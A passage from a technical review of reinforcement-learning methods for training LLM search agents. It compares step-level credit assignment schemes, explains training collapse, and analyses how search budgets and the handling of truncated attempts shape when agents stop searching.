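| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% (1.72) | 47.2% (1.62) | 49.1% (2.99) | 44.6% (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% (2.09) | 44.6% (1.58) | 33.8% (2.72) | 41.8% (2.01) |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% (2.13) | 45.4% (1.61) | 42.9% (1.92) | 44.9% (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% (2.11) | 41.2% (1.67) | 38.1% (2.01) | 41.3% (1.88) |
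| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5% (1.99) | 43.5% (1.61) | 29.7% (1.00) | 40.5% (1.74) |

The outcome reward came first in three of the five settings, but by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. Averaged over all five, Search-R1 and GiGPO tied at 44.4%, ahead of Tree-GRPO at 42.6% and IGPO at 38.7%. These results are evidence against the claim that agents need step-level credit to learn this kind of task, but they don't show that the outcome reward is better.

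GiGPO led to fewer searches than the outcome reward in every setting. IGPO led to more searches only with the Hermes format. With tags it led to slightly fewer, and the base model trained with IGPO searched just once per question and scored badly. Zhao and colleagues think this model's answer probabilities were too noisy to serve as a reward.

Zhao and colleagues ran the Qwen3-8B Hermes agents on 2,000 further questions to see what the agents had learned about searching. At each step, they also gave the untrained model the same search history and asked it for the next query. For each search, they measured recall (the share of the marked supporting documents that it found) and overlap (the share of its results that earlier searches had already returned).

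| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64.0% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.7% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.9% | 7.6% | 36.0% | 8.7% |

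Only GiGPO improved recall. Its agent searched less often but wrote better queries, which is desirable when searches are limited. The Search-R1 agent learned to look for new documents, though its queries found less of the marked evidence than the untrained model's.

IGPO's overlap was 40.2%, and the untrained model reached 36.0% from the same histories. Most of the repetition therefore seems to come from searching again when little new remained to be found, not from poor queries. The extra searches may not have been entirely wasted, since this agent had the most right answers. Tree-GRPO's repetition is different, because the untrained model repeated far fewer results from the same point.

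### How shared steps can make training collapse

Good searches in failed attempts can also destabilise training. Deng and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model collapsed during training, which they attribute partly to its right and wrong attempts sharing the same first searches.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in principle a first search that all attempts share should be pushed up and down about equally. But Deng and colleagues show mathematically that the downward push can be stronger when the model assigns the wrong attempts low probability yet represents them internally in much the same way as the right ones. Improbable text has a larger effect on the update, and the similarity carries that effect over to the right attempts. Search results make this worse, because the model didn't write them and is less certain of the text it generates after them.

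They checked this by applying a single GRPO update to the model and measuring how the probability of its correct attempts changed. Between training steps 120 and 140, the update made correct attempts less probable for more than half of the questions tested. Less probable attempts cause larger updates, which lower the probabilities further. The reward was still rising when this decline began, so it gave no early warning. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four models tested, and before the end the three-billion-parameter model was writing nonsense.

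Deng and colleagues keep the outcome reward but add a penalty when an update makes a search or answer less probable in an attempt that did at least as well as the group's average. This raised the seven-billion-parameter base model from 35.0% to 48.0% and the instruction-tuned version from 39.6% to 48.3%. The lower figures are Search-R1's published GRPO results, from before training collapsed. Deng and colleagues list 43.9% for Tree-GRPO at this size, so some of the advantage that step-level methods have over plain GRPO may come from more stable training.

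The three-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once, so Deng and colleagues had to adjust the remedy for it. Protecting its answers as strongly as its searches raised its average score only from 31.2% to 36.0%. Protecting the answers less, to discourage early answering, raised the average to 44.0%. On MuSiQue, where many questions need three or four lookups, the model scored 8.2% with equal protection and 19.7% with weaker protection for answers.

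### Step-level credit in longer searches

The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained made about two searches per question, so there were few steps to divide credit among. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level credit on attempts of up to 60 tool calls. Its training questions require the agent to combine information from several documents, and the agent can search for documents, open them and search within them.

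Like IGPO, TRACE rewards a tool call for making the reference answer more probable, but it measures this with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let dₖ be the remaining gap after k calls, which is the negative of the answer's average log-probability per token, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

If three calls reduce the gap from 5 to 2.5, leave it at 2.5 and then reduce it to 1, their credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.92. The total is log(5/1) ≈ 1.61, the same as without the useless second call, so an agent can't collect more credit by padding its search. In practice, Tao and colleagues spread credit over three successive calls, because a search may only list a page that the agent opens later. This makes the protection against padding approximate.

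TRACE was tested on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, using BrowseComp-Plus and three question sets that require searching the live web. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average score from 29.5% to 34.0% for the smaller model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for the larger one. With TRACE, the smaller model's attempts also grew longer earlier in training. But most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO alone raised the smaller model's score from 7.2% to 30.0%, while TRACE raised it to 35.6%. The added credit also needs careful tuning. Spreading it over the longest span tested reduced the score to 28.9%, below GRPO alone, though this was a single run.

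Other methods measure the value of a search in related ways. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the answer's probability given the real search results with its average probability given randomly chosen documents. *LOTAPO* (2026) deletes one search turn from a finished attempt and measures how the answer's probability changes. If two searches found the same fact, deleting either one might change little, so both could get too little credit. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. use a teacher model and build the reward from differences in value between states, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. They report an 11.8% improvement in exact match over PPO for a seven-billion-parameter model.

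GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO in the TRACE experiments, averaging 26.5% with the smaller model and 29.7% with the larger. One likely reason is that search agents seldom reach the same state twice. Over 65% of states recurred in ALFWorld, a simulated household where Feng and colleagues raised a small model's success rate from 72.8% to about 86%. But when *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grouped search steps by the similarity of the retrieved text, 79.4% of the groups contained only one step. GiGPO has nothing to compare such a step with, so it falls back on the ordinary GRPO advantage.

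KnowGPO instead groups steps by what the agent has established so far. It breaks each question into the facts needed to answer it, and an outside language model checks which of them the retrieved documents support. Steps that start from the same set of facts form a group, and the reward for a search is the number of new facts it adds. Only 19.0% of these groups contained a single step. To draw up the list of facts, the method needs the outside model and at least one successful attempt at each training question.

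Chen and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B model that had already learned to search by imitation:

| Test set | GRPO | GiGPO | IGPO | KnowGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 32.9% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 38.8% |
| GAIA (text questions) | 35.0% | 35.0% | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Xbench, May 2025 | 46.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Xbench, October 2025 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 36.0% |

Replacing KnowGPO's count of new facts with GiGPO's discounted return, while keeping KnowGPO's groups, lowered the score on BrowseComp-ZH from 38.8% to 32.8%, about the same as GRPO's. The researchers think the discounted return makes a search's credit depend too much on what the agent does later.

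They also argue that KnowGPO teaches the agent to stop when it has enough evidence. On questions that only the KnowGPO agent answered correctly, it averaged 9.8 search turns and the GRPO agent 11.6. But on questions that only the GRPO agent answered correctly, the KnowGPO agent averaged 10.4 turns and the GRPO agent 9.5. In both cases the agent that failed searched more, which is common in long searches whatever the training method. Where both agents were right, the KnowGPO agent averaged 6.3 turns, about 10% fewer than the GRPO agent's 7.0.

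## What a search budget is and what happens when it runs out

A search budget is any limit on how much an agent may search in one attempt. Developers can set this limit in several ways, and they must decide how to treat an attempt that reaches it without an answer. That decision can reverse what the agent learns, even when the limit stays the same.

### Kinds of budget

A turn limit is the maximum number of turns or tool calls, and some papers call it the horizon. Papers differ in what they count as a turn. In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues count every action, including invalid ones and the answer, so their limit of four leaves room for only three searches. In GRASP, Gandhi and colleagues also count the answer, and their agent uses a separate turn each time it opens a paragraph found by a search. Zhao and colleagues count only turns with a tool call, so their limit of four allows four searches.

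In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present AnySearch, a training method that limits how many times an agent can search but not how long it can reason. The agent starts with a budget of B searches and loses one each time it calls the search engine. When the budget reaches zero, the agent can no longer search, but it can still reason and answer. Sun and colleagues limit searches because each call costs far more than generating the same amount of text with the model, and because the returned documents make up most of the tokens.

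Turn limits and call limits differ most when an agent can send several queries at once. In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), the agent can make up to five tool calls per turn, so ten turns could include up to 50 calls. *Long-MDR* removes the difference by giving a reward of zero to any attempt that makes more than one call in a turn.

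A context limit is the maximum number of tokens an attempt may hold. It also limits the number of searches, since queries, results and reasoning all use tokens. In *VSearcher*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches the web with text and images, allowing it 30 steps and a response of 28,000 tokens. If tool results count towards the response, an attempt that used all 30 steps would have an average of about 930 tokens per step. At 1,500 tokens per step, it would run out of tokens after 18 steps. Longer search results can therefore reduce the number of searches an agent can make, even if the step limit stays the same.

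A time limit ends an attempt after a fixed period. VSearcher allows two and a half hours, or five minutes for each of the 30 steps, so this limit probably catches only attempts that have got stuck. Whether an attempt finishes in time depends on the speed of the search engine and the computers as well as on the agent's behaviour, so the same sequence of searches could finish on one day and run out of time on another. GRASP's 180-second limit applies to a single tool call rather than the whole attempt.

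A charge in the reward sets no maximum but makes each search or turn lower the score. GRASP combines a charge with its turn limit. If the answer's F1 is above 0.5, the attempt earns an extra

0.15 × (T − n) / T,

where T = 10 is the limit and n is the number of turns used. Answering in the third turn earns 0.105 and answering in the tenth earns nothing, so each additional turn costs 0.015.

Developers can also state a budget in the prompt. In the first phase of AnySearch training, the agent sees at every turn its total search budget, how many searches it has used and how many it has left. In the second phase, it sees only the total, at the start.

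A system can enforce a search budget without telling the agent about it. Search-R1 and GRASP both enforce a limit, but in each the agent is told in its prompt that it can use the tools as often as it wants. Gandhi and colleagues include the number of remaining turns in their mathematical description of what the agent knows, but leave it out of their prompt. An agent that doesn't know its limit can't ration its searches within an attempt, although training can still adapt its general habits to the limit.

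### Limits in published training runs

Published turn and call limits range from a handful to 100. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) allowed 100 turns when they taught an existing search agent to use image tools.

| Training run | Parameters | Limit | What counts towards it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (Search-R1) | 3 to 14 billion | 4 | every action, including the answer | 4,096 tokens |
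| Zhao and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | 4 | turns with a tool call | 4,096 tokens |
| Sun and colleagues (AnySearch) | 4 to 8 billion | 5 | searches | penalty on length |
| Gandhi and colleagues (GRASP) | 3 billion | 10 | every turn, including the answer | 6,144 tokens, 180 seconds per tool call |
| *VSearcher* | 8 billion | 30 | steps | 28,000 tokens, 2.5 hours |
| *Long-MDR* | 9 billion | 75 | turns with a tool call | 128,000 tokens |
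| *ToolAnchor* | 30 billion | 100 | turns | 10,000 tokens per response |

Some of these limits changed during training. AnySearch used budgets from one to five searches, and Long-MDR started with 25 turns and moved to 50 and then 75. ToolAnchor lists its limit only as a maximum response length. This limit presumably applies to each response, since 100 turns would hardly fit in 10,000 tokens.

The runs with higher limits also use larger models, harder questions and more tools, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. Agents also don't necessarily use up a high limit, and a limit is binding only for attempts that would otherwise have gone past it. Before the ToolAnchor training, the model averaged about 38 tool calls on a sample of 100 visual search questions, so the 100-turn limit probably affected only a minority of attempts.

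### The limit in training and the limit in use

The limit in training affects what the agent learns, and it can differ from the limit used when the finished agent is tested or deployed. Long-MDR trained with up to 75 turns, but its main results come from tests with 50. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of browsing questions that involve images, the agent scored 42.3% with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50. The extra turns may not explain the whole difference, because the 50-turn tests blocked websites that contain the benchmark or its answers, while the 75-turn score comes from a check during training that may not have blocked them.

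Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, write SR(K; π) for the success rate of a policy π under a limit of K steps. Their experiments use AppWorld and BFCL, which test agents on tasks with software tools instead of search questions, but the notation applies equally to search. If K_train is the limit in training and K_use the limit in use, the success rate of the finished agent is

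SR(K_use; π), where π is the policy that training under K_train produced.

Changing K_use doesn't change the policy. If the agent doesn't know the limit and unfinished attempts count as failures, raising K_use cannot lower the success rate, apart from chance variation, because each attempt proceeds as before up to the old limit and those that were cut off there can continue. Changing K_train produces a different policy, which may do better or worse at any given K_use. If researchers raise both limits together and the score improves, they can't tell whether the old agent was running out of calls or had learned to stop too early.

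For a given model and task, there is a saturation point beyond which raising the limit no longer improves results. *Elastic Horizon* calls this the "effective interaction frontier" and predicts that it will move during training, since a more capable agent may be able to solve tasks that need longer attempts.

### What happens to unfinished attempts

Truncation is the forced end of an attempt that reaches any hard limit without a final answer. In TRACE, for example, Tao and colleagues stop an attempt when it reaches the turn limit, the context limit or the limit on generated text. Researchers use several different rules to score these unfinished attempts in training.

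Some training methods give zero reward to an attempt that runs out of budget. *Elastic Horizon* does this when an attempt reaches K steps without completing its task, so the attempt scores the same as a failed one. Search-R1 has the same effect because its exact-match reward is zero when there is no answer. *Goal-Directed Search* is harsher, giving −1 to an unfinished attempt and between 0 and 1 to a submitted answer. A wrong answer therefore scores a full point more than no answer, and a perfect answer scores a full point more than a wrong one.

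When the budget runs out, the program can block further searches and make the agent answer from what it has found, as in AnySearch. The attempt can still earn a reward, but the score then depends partly on how well the agent guesses from incomplete evidence.

**Leave it out of the update but keep it in the average.** Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, use this rule for the 10 to 15% of attempts that exceed their token or turn limit. The unfinished attempts count when the program calculates the group's advantages, but the update ignores the tokens in them. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to look for clues in long videos, writes the rule as

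A′ᵢ = Mᵢ · Aᵢ,

where Mᵢ is 1 if attempt i stayed within both the turn limit and the context limit, and 0 otherwise. The purpose is to avoid penalising attempts for being long. Video-o3 also divides the total by the number of finished attempts. If two of eight attempts are unfinished, each of the other six therefore has a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/8.

One option is to **drop the unfinished attempt entirely**, so that it counts in neither the update nor the group average. *EasyPPO* (2026) explains a weakness of this rule in PPO, which uses a critic's prediction instead of the group average. A critic that learns only from finished attempts predicts E[R | s, C], the expected reward given the text so far (s) and that the attempt finishes (C), when it should predict E[R | s], which includes the chance of not finishing. As a result, training improves the reward among finished attempts without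 directly encouraging the policy to finish. In the paper's experiment, finished attempts earned higher rewards, but almost all attempts were truncated and the overall reward stayed low.

EasyPPO addresses this by training the critic on all attempts but leaving unfinished ones out of the policy update. This is the PPO counterpart of Zeng and colleagues' rule. Because the critic's estimates now reflect that unfinished attempts tend to earn less, training encourages the policy to finish.

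Reaching a context limit does not always end the attempt. *REDSearcher* (2026) deletes the whole history of tool calls once the context approaches the limit, keeps the question and lets the agent start again. The agent gains room for more searches but loses the text of everything it has found. *LexiHorizon* (2026) similarly abandons the current search path when it becomes too long, up to a maximum number of times per attempt. The discarded text still uses computation, but the policy update excludes it, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the searches in it.

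### Does leaving out unfinished attempts help?

The best way to treat attempts that run out of budget may depend on why they run out. Two papers on reasoning without search compared ways of treating answers that exceeded a token limit. One of them, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), trained a model on mathematics in stages with increasing limits. It argues that negative rewards for truncated answers add a lot of noise to training, because the limit may have cut off sound reasoning. But in the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, penalising truncated answers worked better than leaving them out of training.

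*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests why the effect of leaving truncated answers out of training depends on the token limit. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the answers that were cut off were mainly unproductive, and some repeated themselves and never finished. A limit of 8,000 tokens also cut off answers that were long for other reasons. Leaving out truncated answers therefore avoids discouraging useful work when the limit is short, but mostly avoids discouraging bad attempts when it is long. Models trained this way with the 20,000-token limit also tended to write longer answers.

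The same reasoning suggests that a search attempt stopped after four turns is more likely to have been heading toward a correct answer than one stopped after 100. But neither paper tested search agents, and web searches can run long for reasons that don't arise in mathematics, such as a page that fails to load.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent approaches a hard question in one of two ways. In 80% of attempts, it searches briefly before answering, and 10% of those answers are right. In the other 20%, it makes eight searches before answering, and 50% of those answers are right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

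With no binding limit, the average reward is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

Before it is divided by the standard deviation, the mean advantage is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08 for a short attempt and 0.50 − 0.18 = +0.32 for a long one, so training favours long attempts.

If we now set a limit of four searches and give unfinished attempts a reward of zero, the short attempts are unaffected, but every long attempt fails. The average reward falls to 0.08, and the mean advantages become +0.02 for short attempts and −0.08 for long ones. Training then favours short attempts, even though they are still right only 10% of the time.

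If the program instead forces an answer after four searches, and this answer is right 15% of the time, the average reward is 0.11. The mean advantages are −0.01 for short attempts and +0.04 for long ones. Long attempts keep their advantage because a forced answer after four searches is right more often than the answer from a short attempt. If forced answers were right less than 10% of the time, training would favour short attempts.

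If the program keeps unfinished attempts in the average but not in the update, the average reward is again 0.08. Short attempts have a mean advantage of +0.02, and long attempts have no direct effect on the update. If the program drops unfinished attempts entirely, only short ones remain. Their average reward is 0.10, so their mean advantage is zero.

To compare the rules, let p be the share of short attempts, and let A_S and A_L be the mean advantages of short and long attempts. The part of the update that changes the balance between them is

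p · A_S · ∇log p + (1 − p) · A_L · ∇log(1 − p) = (A_S − A_L) · ∇p,

where ∇p is the direction in which changing the parameters makes short attempts more common. The difference A_S − A_L therefore measures how strongly training favours short attempts. An attempt that the update ignores counts as having an advantage of zero.

| Treatment of long attempts | Average reward | Short | Long | Push towards short attempts |
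|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding limit | 0.18 | −0.08 | +0.32 | −0.40 |
| Limit of four, forced answer | 0.11 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Limit of four, dropped entirely | 0.10 | 0 | ignored | 0 |
| Limit of four, in the average only | 0.08 | +0.02 | ignored | +0.02 |
| Limit of four, scored 0 | 0.08 | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Limit of four, scored −1 | −0.12 | +0.22 | −0.88 | +1.10 |

Even forcing an answer removes most of the incentive to search longer, reducing the push towards long attempts from 0.40 to 0.05. Using unfinished attempts only to compute the average still favours short attempts, but a fifth as strongly as scoring them zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these numbers but not their signs.

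The limit also makes it more likely that all attempts at a question fail, and then the agent learns nothing from that group of attempts. With groups of eight, the chance that all eight fail is 20% without a binding limit (0.82⁸), 39% with forced answers and 51% when unfinished attempts score zero.

The example is simplified because it gives the agent only two fixed ways of searching. A real agent could respond to the limit by learning to do in four searches what used to take eight, and would then lose little.

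### Two routes to shorter search

A limit can shorten an agent's searches in two ways. The direct way is to penalise long attempts. When unfinished attempts score zero, each long attempt in the example has an advantage of −0.08, so training makes all of its searches less likely, even the useful ones.

The limit also leaves the agent only short successes to learn from, because without forced answers every right answer comes from a short attempt. If unfinished attempts count towards the average reward but are not trained on, a right short attempt has an advantage of +0.92 and a wrong one −0.08. Training therefore reinforces what the successful short attempts have in common, and the agent never sees that a longer search could have worked.

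Dropping unfinished attempts removes the penalty and, in the example, the overall push towards short attempts. But a correct short attempt still has an advantage of +0.90. With many questions, as in real training, most correct short attempts would come from questions that need few searches or that the model can answer from memory. Habits that work on these questions, such as answering after the second search, may then carry over to harder ones. The example has only one question, so it can't show how strong this effect is.

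Raising the limit later may not undo the change. If long attempts have fallen from 20% to 1% of all attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no long ones. The agent would then rarely try the longer searches the new limit allows.

An agent can also search too little even when no limit stops it. Zeng and colleagues report that agents often answer after too few queries. They attribute this to the starting model, since reinforcement learning builds on what the model already tries. So before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate successful attempts that followed randomly generated plans of searches and page visits. This improved results by up to 6.0% over earlier agents with an eight-billion-parameter model. The gain fits their explanation, but the imitated attempts also taught the model to open web pages more often, so longer searching may not be the only cause.

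### When an agent should stop

A small number of searches doesn't by itself show that an agent stopped too early. That depends on what another search could have achieved. Let p_now be the chance of a right answer if the agent answers immediately, and p_on the chance if it searches again and then continues as well as it can within its budget. Let c be the expected cost of the additional searches, in the same units as the reward. The agent should search again if

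p_on − p_now > c.

In other words, it should search again if the expected gain exceeds the cost. This gives the following definitions:

- **Premature stopping** is answering although the expected gain from further searches within the budget exceeds their cost.
- **Efficient stopping** is answering when the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost.
- **Over-search**, as in the *Curious* run, is making a call that does not raise the chance of a right answer.
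- **Truncation** is a forced end at a limit. The agent did not choose to stop, so it can happen whether or not another search was worthwhile.

All of these except truncation depend on what the agent could expect at the time, not on how a search turned out, so a sensible query that finds nothing is not over-search.

A three-hop question might ask when the university attended by a film's director was founded. The agent must find the director, then the university, then the year. It first searches for the film's title, but finds only passages about a novel with the same name. We assume that a guess would now be right 5% of the time, that each further lookup succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that each search lowers the reward by 0.05.

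If the agent has three searches left, all three must succeed, which has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of happening. Including the 5% chance of guessing correctly after a failure, the chance of a right answer is about 54%. The expected gain from searching is 0.49 and the penalty is at most 0.15, so answering immediately would be premature stopping.

An agent with only two searches left can't complete the chain. Unless partial evidence would improve its guess, it gains nothing by searching further, and answering immediately is efficient. If it guesses after one failed query, its behaviour looks the same as that of an agent that guessed after one failed query with enough searches left to finish. The two attempts differ only in the remaining budget, so an agent that doesn't know its limit can't tell whether it could still complete the chain.

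With seven searches left, the agent can retry failed lookups. The chance that at least three searches succeed is more than 99%, and the agent needs 3.75 searches on average, for a total penalty of about 0.19. The extra searches therefore raise the chance of a right answer from 54% to almost 100%, mostly because the agent can recover from bad queries, which it can't do when the limit equals the number of hops.

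This case also shows why p_on must cover the whole remaining search. Finding the director doesn't by itself make the founding year easier to guess. If p_on covered only the next search, that search would appear to offer no gain, and the agent would stop even with seven searches left.

Repeating the failed query word for word would be over-search, since a fixed collection returns the same passages. Rewording it would give the agent a new chance of finding the director. The stopping rule alone doesn't identify the repeated query as over-search, because it compares continuing with answering immediately, and continuing may still be worthwhile after a wasted call. Identifying over-search requires comparing the attempt with the same attempt without the call in question. Once the agent has found the year, checking it in another source might raise the chance of a right answer from 95% to 97%. This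 check isn't over-search, because it raises the chance, but the agent should stop because the gain of 0.02 is less than the 0.05 needed to justify a call.

Real failures are harder to judge than this calculation assumes. *LexiHorizon* notes that when a search tool depends on exact wording, an agent can't directly tell whether a search failed because the query was poor or because it was looking for the wrong thing. A few rewordings may be enough to fix a poor query, but they could all fail if the agent is looking for the wrong thing. Each search would then no longer have an independent 80% chance of success, and seven more searches could be much less useful.

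If the reward has no penalty for searching, c is zero, and the drawback of each search is that it uses up part of the limit. What the agent should do at the end then depends on how unfinished attempts are handled. Suppose it has one action left and a 5% chance of guessing correctly. If unfinished attempts score zero, another search earns nothing, so the agent should guess. If the program forces an answer after the last search, the agent loses nothing by searching once more, provided the new passages don't mislead it.

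## Short limits and stopping too early

An agent trained under a short limit may learn to stop too early, and may keep doing so when it has more room. The argument for this rests on three claims:

1. Attempts that need more turns than the limit allows cannot succeed in training.
2. Training therefore makes short attempts more common.
3. The agent keeps this habit when developers lift the limit.

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good. Results for agents that navigate websites support the third, but results for search agents are mixed.

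### What a short limit rules out

The first claim is almost true by definition, but how much it matters depends on the questions. Search-R1's limit of four actions leaves room for three searches. This is enough for a two-hop question even if one search fails, but about 17% of the answerable MuSiQue validation questions have four hops. An agent can answer these correctly only if it already knows one of the facts, finds two of them in one passage, or guesses.

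Harder questions seem to need longer attempts. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that limits of ten turns or fewer keep agents from learning complex strategies. They present ASearcher, a family of search agents trained with higher limits. When they forced the largest agent, which has 32 billion parameters, to take a minimum number of turns, its average accuracy on three sets of hard questions rose as they raised the minimum. Without that minimum, the agent was stopping too early, even though it had trained with a limit of 128 turns.

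### Web agents limited to 5, 10 or 20 steps

The most direct test of the argument comes from web navigation rather than question answering. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a content management system. At each step, the agent can click, type, scroll, go back, search or finish with an answer. Most tasks need about six steps. Shen and colleagues trained agents on 750 tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps, then tested them on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30.

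Their training method imitates successful attempts and ignores all others, so it never penalises an attempt for being long. A limit can still make short attempts more common. In the earlier example of an agent that mixes short and long attempts, the long ones produce 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%, of the successes without a limit, but none with a limit of four searches. With that limit, the average push towards short attempts is +0.10, the same as when unfinished attempts score zero and training subtracts the group average, because subtracting an average changes how much the updates vary but not their average direction.

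Shen and colleagues report the results mainly as curves. With a training limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly, but its success rate later fell. In testing, it often stopped too early even though it was allowed up to 30 steps. With a limit of 20, the agent learned more slowly and its attempts grew longer. At first it seemed to go back and try random links for their own sake, but it later recovered and reached a success rate of about 29%, compared with 23.8% for the untrained model. The longer limit helped most on the content management system, which required more exploration, and made little difference on the forum.

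The decline under the limit of 5 may also be due to overfitting, because a short limit yields fewer and shorter successful attempts for the agent to learn from. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a lower learning rate can reduce the decline, though they don't think it solves the underlying problem.

They tested the limit of 10 in larger experiments, with many more training tasks, and compared it with a limit of 30:

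| Test set | Untrained | Limit of 10 | Limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites) | 55.8% | 59.1% | 45.2% |
| WebArena (all 812 tasks) | 18.3% | 23.8% | 19.0% |

With the limit of 10, attempts on a held-out set of 78 WebVoyager tasks became steadily shorter during training, and the agent went back or used a search engine less often. In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *Thinking vs. Doing*, a team member explains that this agent often ended a task after wrongly judging that it had succeeded. Most of its successes in training came from easy tasks, which taught it to end attempts too readily.

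But the agent with the limit of 10 did better than the one with the limit of 30. According to the same comment, successful attempts under the longer limit contained many poor steps, which the agent then learned to imitate. The effect of the short limit varied widely by website. It raised success from 32.3% to 74.1% on Amazon, but lowered it from 65.6% to 50.0% on the BBC's site and from 54.8% to 41.9% on a map site. These figures are rough because each site had about 33 tasks. A limit that grew during training gave the best average on both test sets.

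### Asking the agent to check again

A short attempt is premature only if further steps would have been worthwhile. To test this, Shen and colleagues let the untrained Gemma model finish each WebArena task, then prompted it to check the page again and either confirm its answer or continue. One such check raised its success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%, and repeated checks raised it to at least 28%. The model changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one task, it had to change an address but stopped when it saw the right address on the page. After the prompt, it clicked the button to make the change.

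These gains seem to come from taking more actions, not just from using more computation. Making the model think longer before each action scored 24.8%, and choosing the most common of several proposed actions scored 25.0%. But the differences are small. Each of the 62 tasks is worth 1.6 points, so a single check gained one or two tasks per run. Repeated checks also sometimes led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, which may explain why results on map tasks got worse.

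This experiment shows that agents can stop when further steps would still be useful. A training limit can't be the cause here, because the model had not yet trained on these tasks. Shen and colleagues also tried the check on agents partway through training with a growing limit. It helped most early in training, when the limit was short. This fits the argument, but the agents had also had less practice at that stage, which could also explain the result.

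### Running out of context

*LexiHorizon* trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to search the live web with a context limit of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, keeping the other settings the same. Another version had the 128,000-token limit but no context window, a mechanism that removes old search results from the context.

| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
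|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
| 64,000 tokens, with window | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| 128,000 tokens, with window | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
| 128,000 tokens, no window | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

The agent trained with 64,000 tokens did much worse than the starting model. Part of the gap may be because this agent apparently also had the lower limit during testing, but missing answers don't explain the whole gap. If the share of valid answers was about the same on each test set, about 34% of this agent's valid answers on XBench were right, compared with 58% for the starting model and 60% for the agent with the higher limit.

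During training with the lower limit, the program cut off many attempts for being too long. The agent's responses then became much shorter, and it used its tools much less. Its reward fell almost to zero, as did its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, tool use rose gradually and then levelled off, the reward generally improved, and entropy did not collapse.

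The decline probably happened as follows. Attempts that reached the limit without an answer earned nothing for accuracy. They could also lose up to 0.3 for unfinished reasoning and the lack of an answer in the required format, so they could score below a finished wrong answer. Training therefore discouraged the searches in these attempts, and attempts became shorter. But with few right answers to reinforce, the agent had little chance to learn how to search well in less space. As entropy fell, attempts at the same question became more alike and earned similar rewards, which left few differences in reward for training to use.

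Many of the short attempts here failed to produce a valid answer, whereas in the simple version of the argument the agent replaces long successes with short ones. The agent used its tools less even though its reward included a small bonus for searching when its answer was at least partly right.

An agent may also use tools less because it has become more efficient. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent's responses became shorter during reinforcement learning while its reward rose. It also completed more questions within its limits, and its scores on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp improved by 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points. By contrast, accuracy and the share of valid answers fell along with tool use under LexiHorizon's lower limit.

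Why 64,000 tokens were too few is unclear. The context window keeps all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent results. The fully trained agent's context therefore held only about 19,000 tokens on average at the end of an attempt, and no more than about 28,000 in 95% of attempts. The limit may also count results that the window has removed. Since the window reduced the context by 79%, the full text would average roughly 92,000 tokens, well over 64,000. Or the limit may have mattered mainly early in training, when the agent searched less efficiently.

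Training with a high limit but no window did not improve the agent. The reward stayed almost flat, and the agent scored slightly below the untrained model on all three test sets. It averaged 29.5 tool calls, compared with 54.9 for the agent with the window, and its context averaged about 51,000 tokens. *LexiHorizon* suggests that old search results interfered with later reasoning. However, removing them can also lose evidence. In 11 of the 55 attempts where the window removed a result containing evidence for the answer, the agent had not recorded that evidence in its reasoning. All 11 had more than 40 tool calls.

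### When a short answer pays

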